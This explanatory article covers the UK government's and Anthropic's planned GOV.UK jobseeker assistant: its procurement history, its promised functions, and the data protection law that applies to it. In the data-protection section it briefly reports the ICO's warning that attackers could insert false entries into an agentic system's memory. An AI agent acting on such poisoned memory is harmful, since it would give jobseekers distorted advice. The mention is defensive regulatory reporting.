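# The GOV.UK jobseeker assistant announced by the UK government and Anthropic in January 2026

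## What the GOV.UK jobseeker assistant is and who is involved

The GOV.UK jobseeker assistant is an AI tool for people looking for work in the United Kingdom. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the American AI company Anthropic announced on 27 January 2026 that they would build it and test it with the public. DSIT promised jobseekers "custom career advice" and help with getting a job in the government press release *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. DSIT wanted the assistant to start with jobseekers and then support people through other "life moments", its phrase for events such as losing a job or moving home that involve several public services. Using the tool would be voluntary, and DSIT expected a pilot to begin before the end of 2026.

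Most of that press release was about a $1 million investment from Meta to bring AI specialists into government. DSIT gave the assistant a few sentences and mentioned neither GOV.UK nor the model behind it. Anthropic said in a longer post of its own that the assistant would belong to GOV.UK, the government's website, and would run on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Anthropic is the supplier, however, so its description does not commit DSIT.

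### The organisations

In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the ministry in charge of technology policy and of getting the rest of the public sector to use AI. It chose Anthropic for the project. The Government Digital Service (GDS), then part of DSIT, runs the GOV.UK app and the GOV.UK website, where central government publishes its guidance and people start applications for passports and benefits. GDS has more than 1,000 staff and took its present form in January 2025, when the government merged several digital teams. Anthropic's engineers were to work alongside GDS's civil servants and developers.

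DSIT no longer exists. In July 2026 the prime minister divided its work among other departments (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). GDS moved to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), and a DCMS management chart from that September still placed the GOV.UK team inside GDS (DCMS, 2026). Responsibility for AI adoption in the public sector moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The people who run the website and those who lead on public-sector AI both worked in DSIT when it announced the assistant, but they now work in different departments. The Cabinet Office did not say which department had inherited the project.

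The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which is not one of these bodies, runs the jobcentres. DWP is the country's biggest public service department and serves about 20 million people. It pays the State Pension, as well as benefits for people of working age and for those who are ill or disabled. Its jobcentres, called Jobcentre Plus, employ work coaches. Andrew Western, the employment minister, told MPs in a written answer in November 2026 that work coaches give personal advice, help people search for vacancies, identify gaps in their skills and point them to training (UK Parliament, *Vocational Guidance*, 2026). That is close to what Anthropic said the assistant would do, but neither DSIT nor Anthropic mentioned DWP when they announced it.

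DWP also planned to launch its own "digital-first" jobs and careers service in England in October 2026, with personalised coaching and job matching. The service is part of the UK government's roadmap for modern digital government, which the Government Digital Service presented earlier in January 2026. Two departments were therefore promising personalised digital careers help to much the same people in the same year.

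Anthropic, which develops Claude, is the government's outside partner on the assistant. It has a London office with research, policy and commercial staff. In February 2025 it signed an agreement with the government to explore uses of AI in public services, and it presented the assistant as one of the first major results of that work.

### Why a jobseeker deals with several bodies

Someone who loses a job in England may need benefits, vacancies, careers advice and perhaps retraining. DWP pays the benefits and helps with the job search. Careers advice used to come from the Department for Education's National Careers Service. The department managed it through nine regional prime contractors and more than 50 subcontractors, as Mellor reported in *New-look Jobcentres to swallow up 1,000 careers advisers*. Anyone could use the careers service, while Jobcentre Plus served only benefit claimants,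 according to FE Week's *DWP to merge Jobcentre Plus and National Careers Service*. But Stephen Evans, chief executive of the Learning and Work Institute, told FE Week that jobcentres had referred most of the careers service's customers. A UK Parliament committee examining the merger of the two described careers guidance for adults as a "patchwork of services".

The government has since brought some of these services together. On 1 October 2026, about 500 qualified careers advisers and 300 back-office staff moved from the contractors into DWP, according to *Hundreds of outsourced careers staff move in-house to DWP* (Mellor, 2026). DWP plans to go on serving about 300,000 people a year, by telephone or face to face in jobcentres, whether or not they claim benefits. The National Careers Service website, renamed "Get careers information and advice", stays open and still helps people find courses.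 DWP's own site, Work Hub, hosts the tools of the new Jobs and Careers Service. These changes came in the year DSIT had planned to pilot its assistant, so any directions it gave to careers advice would have needed updating in October.

Those arrangements apply to England. In Scotland and Wales, DWP still helps people find work, but the Scottish and Welsh governments are responsible for careers and skills support. In Northern Ireland, the Northern Ireland Executive delivers employment, skills and careers support. DWP tells its staff to fit their help around the relevant careers service and not duplicate it. Neither DSIT nor Anthropic said in January whether the assistant would cover all four nations or how it would deal with the differences between them.

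Much of the difficulty for people out of work is knowing who to approach. Anthropic said the assistant would address this through routing, which means using a person's circumstances to work out which service they need and directing them to it. How reliably software can do this depends largely on the kind of software.

### Language models, chatbots and agentic systems

Claude is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text in response. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting billions of numbers inside the program until it predicts well what comes next, and then trains it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The model produces its reply one word or part of a word at a time. It can look things up only if someone has connected it to a source. Its reply reflects patterns in the training text, some of which may be out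 of date, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one.

Suppose someone in Leeds has lost a warehouse job and wants to train as a bookkeeper but cannot pay for the course. A language model on its own would probably offer sensible general suggestions and name a few funding schemes, but one of them might have closed since the developer collected the training text, and another might exist only in Wales.

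A chatbot that answers from a fixed set of documents reduces this risk because the software gives the model relevant text before it replies. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains this method, called retrieval-augmented generation. The software splits the documents into short sections and stores each one with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question into the same kind of list and finds the sections whose numbers are closest. It then passes those sections to the language model with an instruction to answer only from them.

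The jobseeker in Leeds would get a summary of the published rules on funded courses, with links to the source pages. If the documents don't cover a question, the chatbot has no information to answer it with, and GDS considers a partial answer, or none, better than a misleading one. The jobseeker would still have to work out whether they meet the rules, find a course and apply for it.

An agentic system can take on some of that remaining work. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, written by Matt Clifford, defines agentic systems as ones that "can be given an objective, then reason, plan and act to achieve it". The language model still only produces text, but the software around it treats some of that text as commands, such as to search a directory, ask the user a question or send a request to another service. The software adds the result to the model's input, the model produces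 the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or the system passes it to a person.

For the jobseeker in Leeds, such a system might begin by asking about age, existing qualifications and benefits. It could then compare the answers with the funding rules, search a course directory for nearby bookkeeping classes, and refer the person to a college or careers adviser. More can also go wrong, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the system records the person's benefit incorrectly at the start, every later step will rely on that mistake, and the person may never see the rule that would have revealed it.

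Anthropic called the jobseeker assistant an agentic system "designed to go beyond answering questions", but it is less clear how far beyond. Anthropic wrote of guiding people through government processes, but neither Anthropic nor DSIT said that the assistant would submit a form or enrol anyone on a course. Anthropic's description could fit anything from an assistant that asks good questions and then directs people to the right office to one that does much more.

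There is no sharp border between an agentic system and a chatbot. GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service's (GDS) own chatbot, lets its language model choose from a predefined set of responses according to what the user seems to want, which is a choice of action in a small way. But GDS's official transparency record of October 2025, *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, states that the chatbot does not make decisions or act on a user's behalf. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports that GDS did not design it to give personalised advice either. Anthropic, by contrast, said the jobseeker assistant would give individually tailored advice.

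### Scan, Pilot, Scale

Anthropic said the project would follow "Scan, Pilot, Scale", the government's three-phase method for adopting AI. The method comes from Clifford's Action Plan of January 2025, which ministers had commissioned within days of the 2024 election. In the scan phase, government studies what AI can do and matches it to the problems where it would help most, partly by talking to suppliers. In the pilot phase, it quickly builds prototypes or buys small trials, evaluates them and publishes the results. It then scales the pilots that worked, using central money and senior support to extend them beyond the organisation that ran them. In DSIT's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the government said it intended to accept these recommendations in full. Under this method, the assistant announced in January 2026 would first be tested, and any wider release would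 depend on the results.

### Three tools that are easy to confuse

Two other government tools do work that resembles the jobseeker assistant's, and both reached the public in 2026.

- **The jobseeker assistant** is the agentic system for GOV.UK that DSIT and Anthropic announced in January 2026, first for people entering or returning to work.
- **GOV.UK Chat** is GDS's Claude-based chatbot for questions about any government guidance on GOV.UK, and users of the GOV.UK app have been able to opt in to it since May 2026, as Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.
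- **The AI work assistant** is a tool that DWP opened as a trial in June 2026 on Work Hub, its site for people looking for a job, training or careers support, and it appears by that name in DWP's *Work Hub accessibility statement*.

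## February to September 2025: the agreement with Anthropic and the search for a supplier

The project's earliest document is a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two parties hope to do together. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it on 13 February 2025. It is short and mostly covers subjects other than public services.

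In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to explore how advanced AI tools could improve people's access to government information and services online. They also wanted to work out good practice for using frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, in the public sector. The government undertook to prioritise public needs, privacy and trust. Anthropic made no commitment as specific, but it would continue researching the security risks of AI systems, and ways to reduce them, with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The two sides also planned to look together into scientific research, the supply chain for AI infrastructure, support for start-ups and universities, and what the government could learn about the economy from Anthropic's data on the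 use of its models.

DSIT and Anthropic called the memorandum voluntary and "not legally binding". They set no budget, deadline or product, and did not mention jobseekers, agentic systems or Claude, which Anthropic named only in its own announcement of the agreement. Their sentence about "future procurement decisions" is clumsy, but presumably means that signing would neither win Anthropic a later contract nor bar it from one.

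An agreement like this can easily produce no results. By March 2026 the government had also signed AI memoranda with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Cohere, according to a written answer by DSIT minister Kanishka Narayan in *Government Departments* (2026), on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. That same month, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* on a freedom of information request, which showed that DSIT had run no trials under the OpenAI memorandum in the seven months since its announcement.

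Progress with Anthropic was also hard to see from outside. In July 2025 an MP asked what the government had done with the company since February. The minister Feryal Clark replied that DSIT had deepened the collaboration as part of its work on "sovereign AI capabilities" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She did not mention GOV.UK, although DSIT had by then been talking to AI companies about an agentic GOV.UK for more than three months.

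### The market notice of March 2025

DSIT approached frontier AI companies on 25 March 2025, less than six weeks after Kyle and Amodei signed the memorandum. DSIT's *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025) is a preliminary market engagement notice, which public bodies use to discuss a possible purchase with suppliers before committing to buy. DSIT stressed that it might never run a competition. If it did, the competition would be one of the first "National AI Tenders", a new kind of competition for AI systems that would serve the whole country.

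DSIT had already done much of the Scan phase. It had formed "two-way partnerships" with AI vendors to learn what agentic systems could do and might soon do. The GOV.UK app team had also done user research into personalised guides, to find out how to make things simpler for people whose problems involve more than one department. DSIT did not name the vendors or give any findings. The memorandum with Anthropic looks like such a partnership, but DSIT could also learn from OpenAI, whose models GDS had tested in earlier versions of GOV.UK Chat.

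For the pilot, DSIT chose people aged 16 to 34 and the subjects of education, apprenticeships and career guidance. The tool was for people deciding what to study or what work to do, whether or not they were unemployed. The target group would have included a 30-year-old in a steady job who was considering an apprenticeship, but not a 50-year-old who had just lost their job.

DSIT wanted agents that could offer personalised information, intelligent routing, action taking and end-to-end support. It did not define these terms, but the example of a 19-year-old looking for an apprenticeship shows roughly what they mean. Personalised information would explain how the rules apply to someone with their age and exam results. Intelligent routing would direct them to the right vacancy service or adviser. Action taking would mean the system submitted the application itself. End-to-end support would continue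 from their first question until the apprenticeship began.

Acting for someone is much harder for a system than explaining or directing, which it can do using published guidance and a few questions. To act, it needs a connection to another organisation's software, proof of who the person is, and permission to act on their behalf. DSIT also wanted the agents to work with existing government digital services, which belong to many different departments.

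### Why DSIT wanted companies with their own models

DSIT encouraged companies that were developing agentic systems with "their own bespoke Large Language Models" to take part. It told consultancies, digital service firms and companies that deploy, integrate or license AI that the early engagement was not relevant to them unless they joined another bidder, but that later contracts might be relevant.

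The notice contains no explicit reason for this. The most likely reason is that DSIT wanted to explore what it called "the art of the possible", and the limits of an agentic system depend heavily on the model inside it. A company that builds on somebody else's model can improve the surrounding software, but unlike the model's developer, it usually cannot retrain the model and may know little about the next version. DSIT had also set out to learn about future developments in the technology, which only the developers could say much about.

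Few companies anywhere train models of this quality, so the restriction left very few potential suppliers. DSIT nonetheless marked the opportunity as particularly suitable for small and medium-sized enterprises and for charities and social enterprises, which seems inconsistent with the restriction. Interested companies could send two people each to a 30-minute webinar on 31 March, only six days after the notice appeared, and the deadline for engagement was the same day. DSIT estimated the value of the contract at £0.

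### The promise and the tender of August 2025

DSIT announced the idea on 16 August 2025 in the press release *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* (2025). The idea was much bolder than anything in the memorandum. DSIT said that AI agents might soon fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments for people, and could deal with dozens of agencies at once on someone's behalf. It compared them with commercial agents that book flights and restaurants. DSIT would try the technology on employment and skills first, by helping young people to take the next step in their education, find an apprenticeship or get career guidance. If that worked, it would experiment with other life events, such as moving home.

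DSIT opened by saying that agentic AI "can reliably complete basic admin tasks", but further down it said the pilot would show whether the technology was ready to do this reliably. The second statement is more believable, since DSIT would have had little reason to run a pilot if it already knew the answer. Kyle was also cautious, saying the government would continue only if the technology proved safe and reliable.

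In the press release, DSIT also asked frontier AI labs to share their expertise and lend specialists to a joint team with the government's own AI experts. By then the department had completed the Scan phase, which had come to include some early prototypes and a look at what data was available.

The formal tender, DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), followed on 18 August. It invited bids to help GDS develop and pilot "GOV.UK Companion", an agentic "virtual companion" within the GOV.UK app. The companion would give people tailored guidance on major life events, beginning with "(re)entering the workforce". The published scope is two sentences long and does not mention forms or appointments. DSIT kept the detail in a tender pack for bidders.

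The competition was open to any company, with or without its own model. Bidders had until noon on 12 September, a little under four weeks. The value was again £0, so there was no price to compare, and DSIT would judge bids on a technical evaluation.

In March DSIT had expected to use the "competitive flexible procedure" introduced by the Procurement Act 2023, which lets a public body design a competition with several rounds. It did not explain why it chose a simple open competition instead. The contract had no monetary value, so it fell below the threshold for the Act's full rules, which probably made the simpler route available.

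### What changed between March and August

The assistant began as an extension of GOV.UK Chat. The title of DSIT's March notice referred to an "agentic AI powered GOV.UK Chat", and the long-term plan was to offer that service to everybody. By August the assistant had become a separate product with its own name and a place in the GOV.UK app, though DSIT described the project as building on GOV.UK Chat's early success. Later reports often confuse the two products because of this shared history.

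DSIT also changed the target group, from people aged 16 to 34 in March, to "young people" in the August press release, to anyone entering or re-entering work in the tender two days later. The last version includes a parent returning to work after ten years at home and a 58-year-old whose factory has closed, but not a school-leaver choosing between university courses. DSIT gave no reason for dropping the age limit. The change made the pilot harder in one respect, because the assistant would have to account for older jobseekers' longer work histories and wider range of benefits and caring duties.

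It is less clear what happened to the four abilities. The tender kept personalised information as "tailored guidance". Its published scope did not mention taking action, such as doing paperwork, which the press release had promoted most. In September, however, the industry body techUK told its members that the companion would be a system that "takes action". DSIT had probably not dropped the idea in the two days between the press release and the tender, but a bidder could have met the published scope with a system that only gave guidance.

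### Working for nothing

According to *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), by the British technology trade association techUK, the winner would work unpaid on a 12-month pilot and concentrate on the parts with the highest technical risk, advanced reasoning and integration. As the pilot developed, DSIT would probably offer other companies paid contracts for work such as security, accessibility, data engineering, evaluation and integration. It encouraged companies to register an interest in this work even if they did not bid for the main tender. But techUK warned that the paid work was not confirmed and still needed approval inside government.

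A large company had several reasons to accept these terms. techUK described the tender as a chance to set the pattern for AI in public services around the world, in a project that might reach more than 15 million people. The winner would get a well-known customer to show to other governments. Its engineers would spend a year learning how GOV.UK works, so they would know more than any rival if DSIT later bought a full service. A national assistant built on the company's model could also bring in steady fees, since developers normally charge for each use, although neither side published terms for that.

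Anthropic's dealings with the US government followed a comparable course. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced a deal under which Anthropic would give agencies technical help deploying Claude (GSA, 2025). In October 2026 the two expanded their partnership with a 40% discount for government customers, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships* page. These deals show why an AI company might commit engineers' time to a government before earning much from it, though they are not evidence of what Anthropic planned in Britain.

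An unpaid pilot limited the public money DSIT put at risk if the idea failed, though GDS still had to supply its own staff. The longer-term risk was that, after a year of joint work, the assistant might fit one company's model so well that changing supplier would be slow and expensive. The government would then have to negotiate a price with the only company that knew the system. To guard against this, DSIT kept ownership of the product.

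One objection to the unpaid terms is that only a rich company can afford to bid. Lending four engineers to the government for a year would take away a fifth of a 20-person firm's workforce and bring in no income, but it would barely affect Anthropic. Even techUK, which was promoting the tender to its members, admitted that the terms were "limiting participation" by smaller companies and pointed them towards the paid contracts instead.

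These terms also fit poorly with the government's own policy. DSIT presented the tender as an application of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, but according to Chambers' *Public Procurement 2025*, that plan encourages departments to pay start-ups for each round they get through in a multi-stage competition. The flexible procedure DSIT had mentioned in March could have included such rounds, but the open competition it ran in August had no obvious place for them.

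Tim Flagg, who heads the AI trade body UKAI, has made a broader version of the complaint. In City AM's *UK AI plans fall short without backing home firms, warns UKAI*, he asked whether British companies were getting "real routes to revenue, reference customers and scale" from the public sector. He was not talking about this tender, but his question applies to it too. The paid contracts might have brought small companies some revenue, but the unpaid partner would get the prestige of having built the government's AI assistant.

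In March 2026, an MP asked how many of DSIT's AI agreements were with companies based in the UK. The minister, Narayan, gave no number but said that all five signatories of memoranda had either headquarters or a "significant office presence" in the country. In a separate answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan pointed to a £500 million fund for British AI companies. The fund supports the industry, but a grant or investment does not give a small company a government customer.

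DSIT showed more interest in small firms in its next big AI competition, for a system to speed up planning decisions. In March 2025 it had only allowed frontier labs to partner with smaller British companies. In November it encouraged the labs to form consortiums with them, and it used a two-stage flexible procedure, according to techUK (2025).

### Whether Anthropic won this tender

Anthropic very probably got the work through the August tender, but this is an inference. Neither DSIT nor Anthropic mentioned the tender when they announced the assistant in January 2026.

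The project closely matches the tender in scope. DSIT had asked for an agentic system for people "(re)entering the workforce", and Anthropic wrote in January of jobseekers "entering or re-entering the workforce". The similar wording is unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic also wrote that DSIT had selected it, which suggests other candidates. Its engineers were to work with GDS, the team for which DSIT had been seeking a partner, and the project was to follow Scan, Pilot, Scale, as the tender had.

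DSIT also reused the wording of its August plan "to use AI agents for national government services" in the January statement quoted in PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026). In a March 2026 answer to Parliament, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the digital government minister, Ian Murray, said GDS was running the pilot to see whether the technology could help people through "complex life events". The tender had used a similar phrase, "major life events".

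Neither announcement in January 2026 used the name GOV.UK Companion, and Anthropic described the assistant as being on GOV.UK without mentioning the app. Anthropic also traced the project back to the memorandum. Narayan made the same connection on 18 March 2026, when an MP asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had agreed to any measurable deliverables under their memoranda. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Narayan listed none, but gave the GOV.UK assistant as an example of the work under way with Anthropic.

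DSIT may have got to know Anthropic through the memorandum and chosen it through the August tender. The memorandum gave Anthropic no right to any work, and Narayan wrote on 24 March that existing procurement rules apply to AI partnerships as they do elsewhere. DSIT therefore probably needed another way to choose a supplier, and the tender is the only known one that fits.

Anthropic's role in GOV.UK Chat does not settle the question either. The company already supplied that tool's model when the tender opened, as Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI admin helpers to boost convenience for citizens* (2025) noted. But civil servants built GOV.UK Chat themselves and were evaluating Claude after earlier tests with OpenAI's models, the minister Baroness Lloyd said in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). GDS's experience of Claude may have helped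 Anthropic when the bids came in, but choosing a partner for a new product is a different decision from choosing a model for GOV.UK Chat.

An award notice would normally show who won the tender, but on 12 March 2026, six months after bidding closed, the official procurement record for DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025) still listed only the market notice and the tender. DSIT may have chosen a supplier without having a duty to publish the contract, which was worth £0. Murray told Parliament that month, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), that the government publishes contracts under the Procurement Act, with the name of the winner, when they are worth more than £12,000. No contract text or freedom of information reply about the tender appears to be public, and any other bidders remain unknown.

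One paid contract may belong to the same project. On 26 January 2026, the day before the announcement, DSIT (2026) awarded Mthree Corporate Consulting £99,000 for cloud engineering on a "GOV.UK Agents initiative", to run until the end of March. The full title in Contracts Finder's *Gov.uk Agents initiative* (2026) includes push notifications, so the work probably concerned the GOV.UK app. It looks like one of the paid contracts that techUK had told its members to expect, although DSIT mentioned neither Anthropic nor the companion in its description. Mthree is not a small firm, although DSIT marked the contract as suitable for small firms.

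## January 2026: what the assistant was to do for jobseekers

DSIT and Anthropic each described the assistant on 27 January 2026. In its press release, the UK government promised career advice and help with getting a job, and said that using the assistant would be optional. Anthropic also promised that the assistant would give users access to training, explain the support available, direct them to services, keep information between visits, and let them control what it kept.

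| Function | Wording in the UK government release | Wording in Anthropic's post |
|---|---|---|
| Career advice | "custom career advice" | "personalized career advice" |
| Getting a job | "help to lock down a job" | "helping people find work" |
| Training | none | "help people access training" |
| Explaining support | none | "explain supports" |
| Routing | none | "intelligently route people to the right services based on individual circumstances" |
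| Memory | none | "maintain context across interactions" |
| Choice and control | "entirely optional" | "full control over their data", with "the ability to opt out at any time" |

Nothing in DSIT's release contradicts Anthropic's list. The two sides probably coordinated, since both texts carry the same remarks from Pip White, who runs Anthropic's UK business. But only the middle column records what a government department undertook to provide. DSIT did not promise memory, for example, so opening the pilot without it would not have broken a commitment. Ian Murray, the only minister quoted in DSIT's release, talked about the AI specialists Meta was paying for and not about the assistant.

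Some press coverage blurred the difference. The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs* presents the plan to connect people with training as DSIT's own. *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services* (Dunton, 2026) keeps to the department's wording and does not mention routing or memory.

### What each function would take

The government and Anthropic both promised career advice tailored to the individual. That could mean anything from an answer based on a job title and postcode to something close to an hour with a careers adviser. For advice of that depth, the system would need the person's work history, qualifications, skills and preferences, as well as current information on which occupations are hiring and what they pay. Neither DSIT nor Anthropic said where this information would come from, or whether qualified careers advisers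 would check the advice.

Helping someone to "lock down a job" could cover drafting a CV, practising for an interview, finding vacancies or applying for them. A language model can help with a CV or an interview using only what the person tells it. To find vacancies it needs a live feed from DWP or a commercial job site, and neither the government nor Anthropic mentioned one. Even with a feed, matching people with vacancies is difficult. In one experiment, the score that France's public employment service uses for matching left 15.4% of jobseekers with no recommendations and 49% with fewer than ten, according to *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026).

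Anthropic's promise on training uses the word "access", which could mean listing nearby courses or checking whether a person qualifies for funding and enrolling them. Listing courses requires a course directory and a location. Checking funding requires the person's age, existing qualifications, income and benefits, and the rules for the part of the UK they live in. Enrolling them requires a connection to the college.

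Explaining support in general terms, using guidance already on GOV.UK, is much easier than telling one person what they would receive. Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low pay, depends on savings, rent, earnings, children and a partner's income. DWP holds many of these facts about people who already claim, but neither the government nor Anthropic said whether the assistant would have access to them. Access would let it skip many questions and avoid some mistakes, though it would have to confirm who the user was, and DWP would have to agree to share the data. Otherwise, it would depend on what people remember and are willing to type.

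Routing needs the same personal facts and an accurate, current list of services. If the assistant only supplies a link, the jobseeker has to explain everything again to the next service. A referral would pass on their details, with their agreement, and might book a time. Anthropic's wording could describe either a link or a referral.

To keep context between visits, the system has to identify returning users, which in practice means an account or something stored on their phone or computer. It also has to store some record of earlier conversations. A full transcript would include everything, even remarks the person has forgotten making, while a short summary would be easier for them to check and correct but might contain the model's mistakes. Anthropic did not say which it planned to store or for how long.

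DSIT's "entirely optional" meant that people could ignore the assistant and deal with government in the usual ways, whereas Anthropic's opt-out was for people who had already started using it and wanted to stop. Most unemployed people on Universal Credit have to agree job-search activities with a work coach, and DWP can cut their payments if they don't carry them out. A coach could in principle make using the assistant one of those activities, even though it was meant to be optional. DSIT did not rule this out, and neither DSIT nor Anthropic said whether DWP staff would be able to see what people had told the assistant.

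The largest omission from the January texts is who would be responsible for wrong advice. A person who misses a claim deadline because of the assistant's advice might reasonably complain to the team that runs GOV.UK, to DWP as the owner of the benefit, or to Anthropic as the maker of the model. The texts contain no complaints route, no promise to correct the loss and no mention of a human adviser for doubtful cases.

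### An illustration: the warehouse worker in Leeds

The example here is again the jobseeker in Leeds who lost a warehouse job and wants to become a bookkeeper. The conversation is invented, and is meant only to show how much each promise covers.

The worker opens the assistant, types that the warehouse has closed and asks what to do now. DSIT and Anthropic both promised career advice, which would include help with this question. It is unclear whether the worker would have to sign in first.

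The assistant was to ask about skills and circumstances. A worker might, for example, have a forklift licence, a good school grade in maths, a rented flat and a back injury that rules out heavy lifting. Only Anthropic wrote of "individual circumstances", but DSIT's custom advice would almost certainly have required some questions too. Neither said which questions the system would ask, or whether it would look up any of the answers in government records.

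The assistant then suggests a bookkeeping course at a local college and a scheme that pays fares to job interviews. Anthropic promised help with training and explanations of support. DSIT promised neither, unless "career advice" covers them. It is unclear whether the assistant would check that the worker qualifies, reserve a place or simply give two links. It might also wrongly tell the worker that studying full time will not affect their Universal Credit. In January, nobody had said who would put things right if the worker then enrolled and the payments stopped.

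A week later the worker returns and says the course is full. Under Anthropic's promise, the assistant should remember the earlier conversation and be able to look for another course without asking about the back injury again. DSIT had not mentioned memory, so an assistant that started over would still have matched DSIT's description.

Finally the worker finds a job and deletes what the assistant remembered. Anthropic did not use the word "delete", but "full control" over what is remembered seems to require it. It is less clear how far the deletion would go. The memory the worker can see might disappear while a transcript remained in a log, Anthropic kept a copy, or the college kept an enquiry the assistant had sent. DSIT assured the worker only that they could stop using the tool.

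### What "agentic" meant in January

In January neither DSIT nor Anthropic repeated the August 2025 talk of agents filling in forms and booking appointments. Anthropic explained "agentic" as "actively guiding people through government processes", which suggests that users would still fill in forms themselves.

The word "agentic" is imprecise, because people use it for systems with quite different amounts of independence. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, published a report on agentic AI in the same month. It uses the term for language models connected to other tools, such as databases, memory and ways of interacting with the world, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI the ICO's early thoughts on the data protection implications* (2026). By that definition, an assistant that kept the Leeds worker's first conversation and searched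 a course directory would probably count as agentic, even if it never sent anything to anyone. It would probably meet the definition in Clifford's Action Plan too, since looking something up is an action.

Neither the government nor Anthropic had publicly committed the January project to completing forms or making bookings, but that does not mean they had dropped the idea. DSIT still placed the assistant within its plan to use AI agents for national services, and a specification would not be expected in a few sentences of a press release about something else. Anthropic's list of uses ends with "and more". Help to "access training" could include enrolment, and help to get a job could include sending applications.

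Still, a supplier has every reason to mention its product's most impressive feature. Anthropic mentioned memory and routing but not form-filling, which suggests that the first version was going to guide people and leave the paperwork to them. This is a guess based on an omission, and a private project plan could easily contradict it.

### What data protection law requires of memory and opting out

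Anthropic wrote that the service would handle all personal information in line with UK data protection law, as any lawful service must. The law's exact requirements depend on choices that neither the government nor Anthropic had announced, and it may require less control over deletion than the "full control" Anthropic offered.

The main statute is the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which requires organisations to have a legal ground for using personal data. For an optional government service, the likely grounds are consent and "public task", which covers data a body needs to carry out an official function. If DSIT relied on consent, people could withdraw it at any time, as easily as they had given it, and could then normally have their stored data erased. If it relied on public task, people could object, but DSIT could continue if it showed compelling reasons, and the right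 to erasure would not cover data it needed for the task. Public bodies often avoid relying on consent because it is valid only if people give it freely, and people may not feel free to refuse the government. If DSIT relied on public task, offering a button that deletes everything would be largely its own choice rather than a legal requirement.

Whichever ground applied, the organisation in charge would have to tell people what the assistant stored, why, and for how long. It could collect only what it needed, would have to correct mistakes, and could not keep data indefinitely just because it might prove useful. An assistant gives better advice the more it retains, but the organisation would have to justify keeping each piece of information. The Leeds worker's back injury raises a further problem, because health information belongs to a protected class of data that an organisation may use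 only under extra conditions. People looking for work often mention their health without being asked, so the designers could not avoid the problem by leaving the question out.

If the assistant had passed the worker's details to a college, the organisation in charge of the data would also normally have to tell the college about an erasure. A supplier that handles data for a department has to follow the department's instructions, including instructions to delete. Neither January text identifies who would be in charge of the data, though DSIT seems the obvious candidate, and neither says whether Anthropic could use the conversations to train later models.

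The ICO holds that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agentic AI they develop, deploy or build into their services, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*. The regulator also warned that an attacker might insert false information into a system's memory. A false entry about a jobseeker's savings or immigration status could distort every later answer, whether it came from an attacker or from an ordinary error by the model. Users would have some chance of noticing such an entry if they could read the memory as well as delete it.

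#### What changed in 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed these rules. Its main data protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026, nine days after the announcement, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. A pilot starting later that year would therefore have fallen under the new rules from its first day.

Parliament made its biggest changes to the law on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a system that allows such decisions with safeguards. The rules cover decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and are made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them give their side and contest it, and provide a human who can intervene. Tighter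 limits still apply to decisions based on health data and other protected information.

Refusing someone a place on a funded scheme would be a decision of this kind, but suggesting a bookkeeping course probably is not, because the worker can ignore it. Routing produces many difficult cases in between. If the assistant concludes that the worker does not qualify for a scheme and so never mentions it, the worker loses the money without a formal refusal to appeal against. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* reports that the ICO advises organisations to work out when an agentic system might "make or contribute to" a decision about someone. The ICO's consultation on new guidance about automated decisions opened only on 31 March, so the builders had to start work without that guidance.

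Other changes affect memory less directly. People can still ask for a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, but the Act confirms that the organisation need only make a reasonable and proportionate search. The Act also lists further uses of data that count as compatible with the original purpose, such as detecting crime, which could matter to a jobseeker who tells the assistant about undeclared earnings. From 19 June 2026, organisations must also have a process for data protection complaints. Kennedys' *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* traces this duty to section 103. The Leeds worker could use that process if a deleted conversation reappeared, but it would not help with wrong advice about Universal Credit unless the advice was based on wrong data about the worker.

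The Act did not create a right to opt out of AI in public services, and it left the rights to object and to erasure largely unchanged. The promise that use would be optional therefore depended on DSIT's policy, while the promise about memory depended on Anthropic's post and whatever DSIT and Anthropic had agreed privately.

### Whether automated advice helps people find work

Neither DSIT nor Anthropic cited any evidence in January that a tool like this gets people into jobs. Economists have tested computer-generated advice on jobseekers in several countries, mostly with much simpler software than Claude, and the results are mixed.

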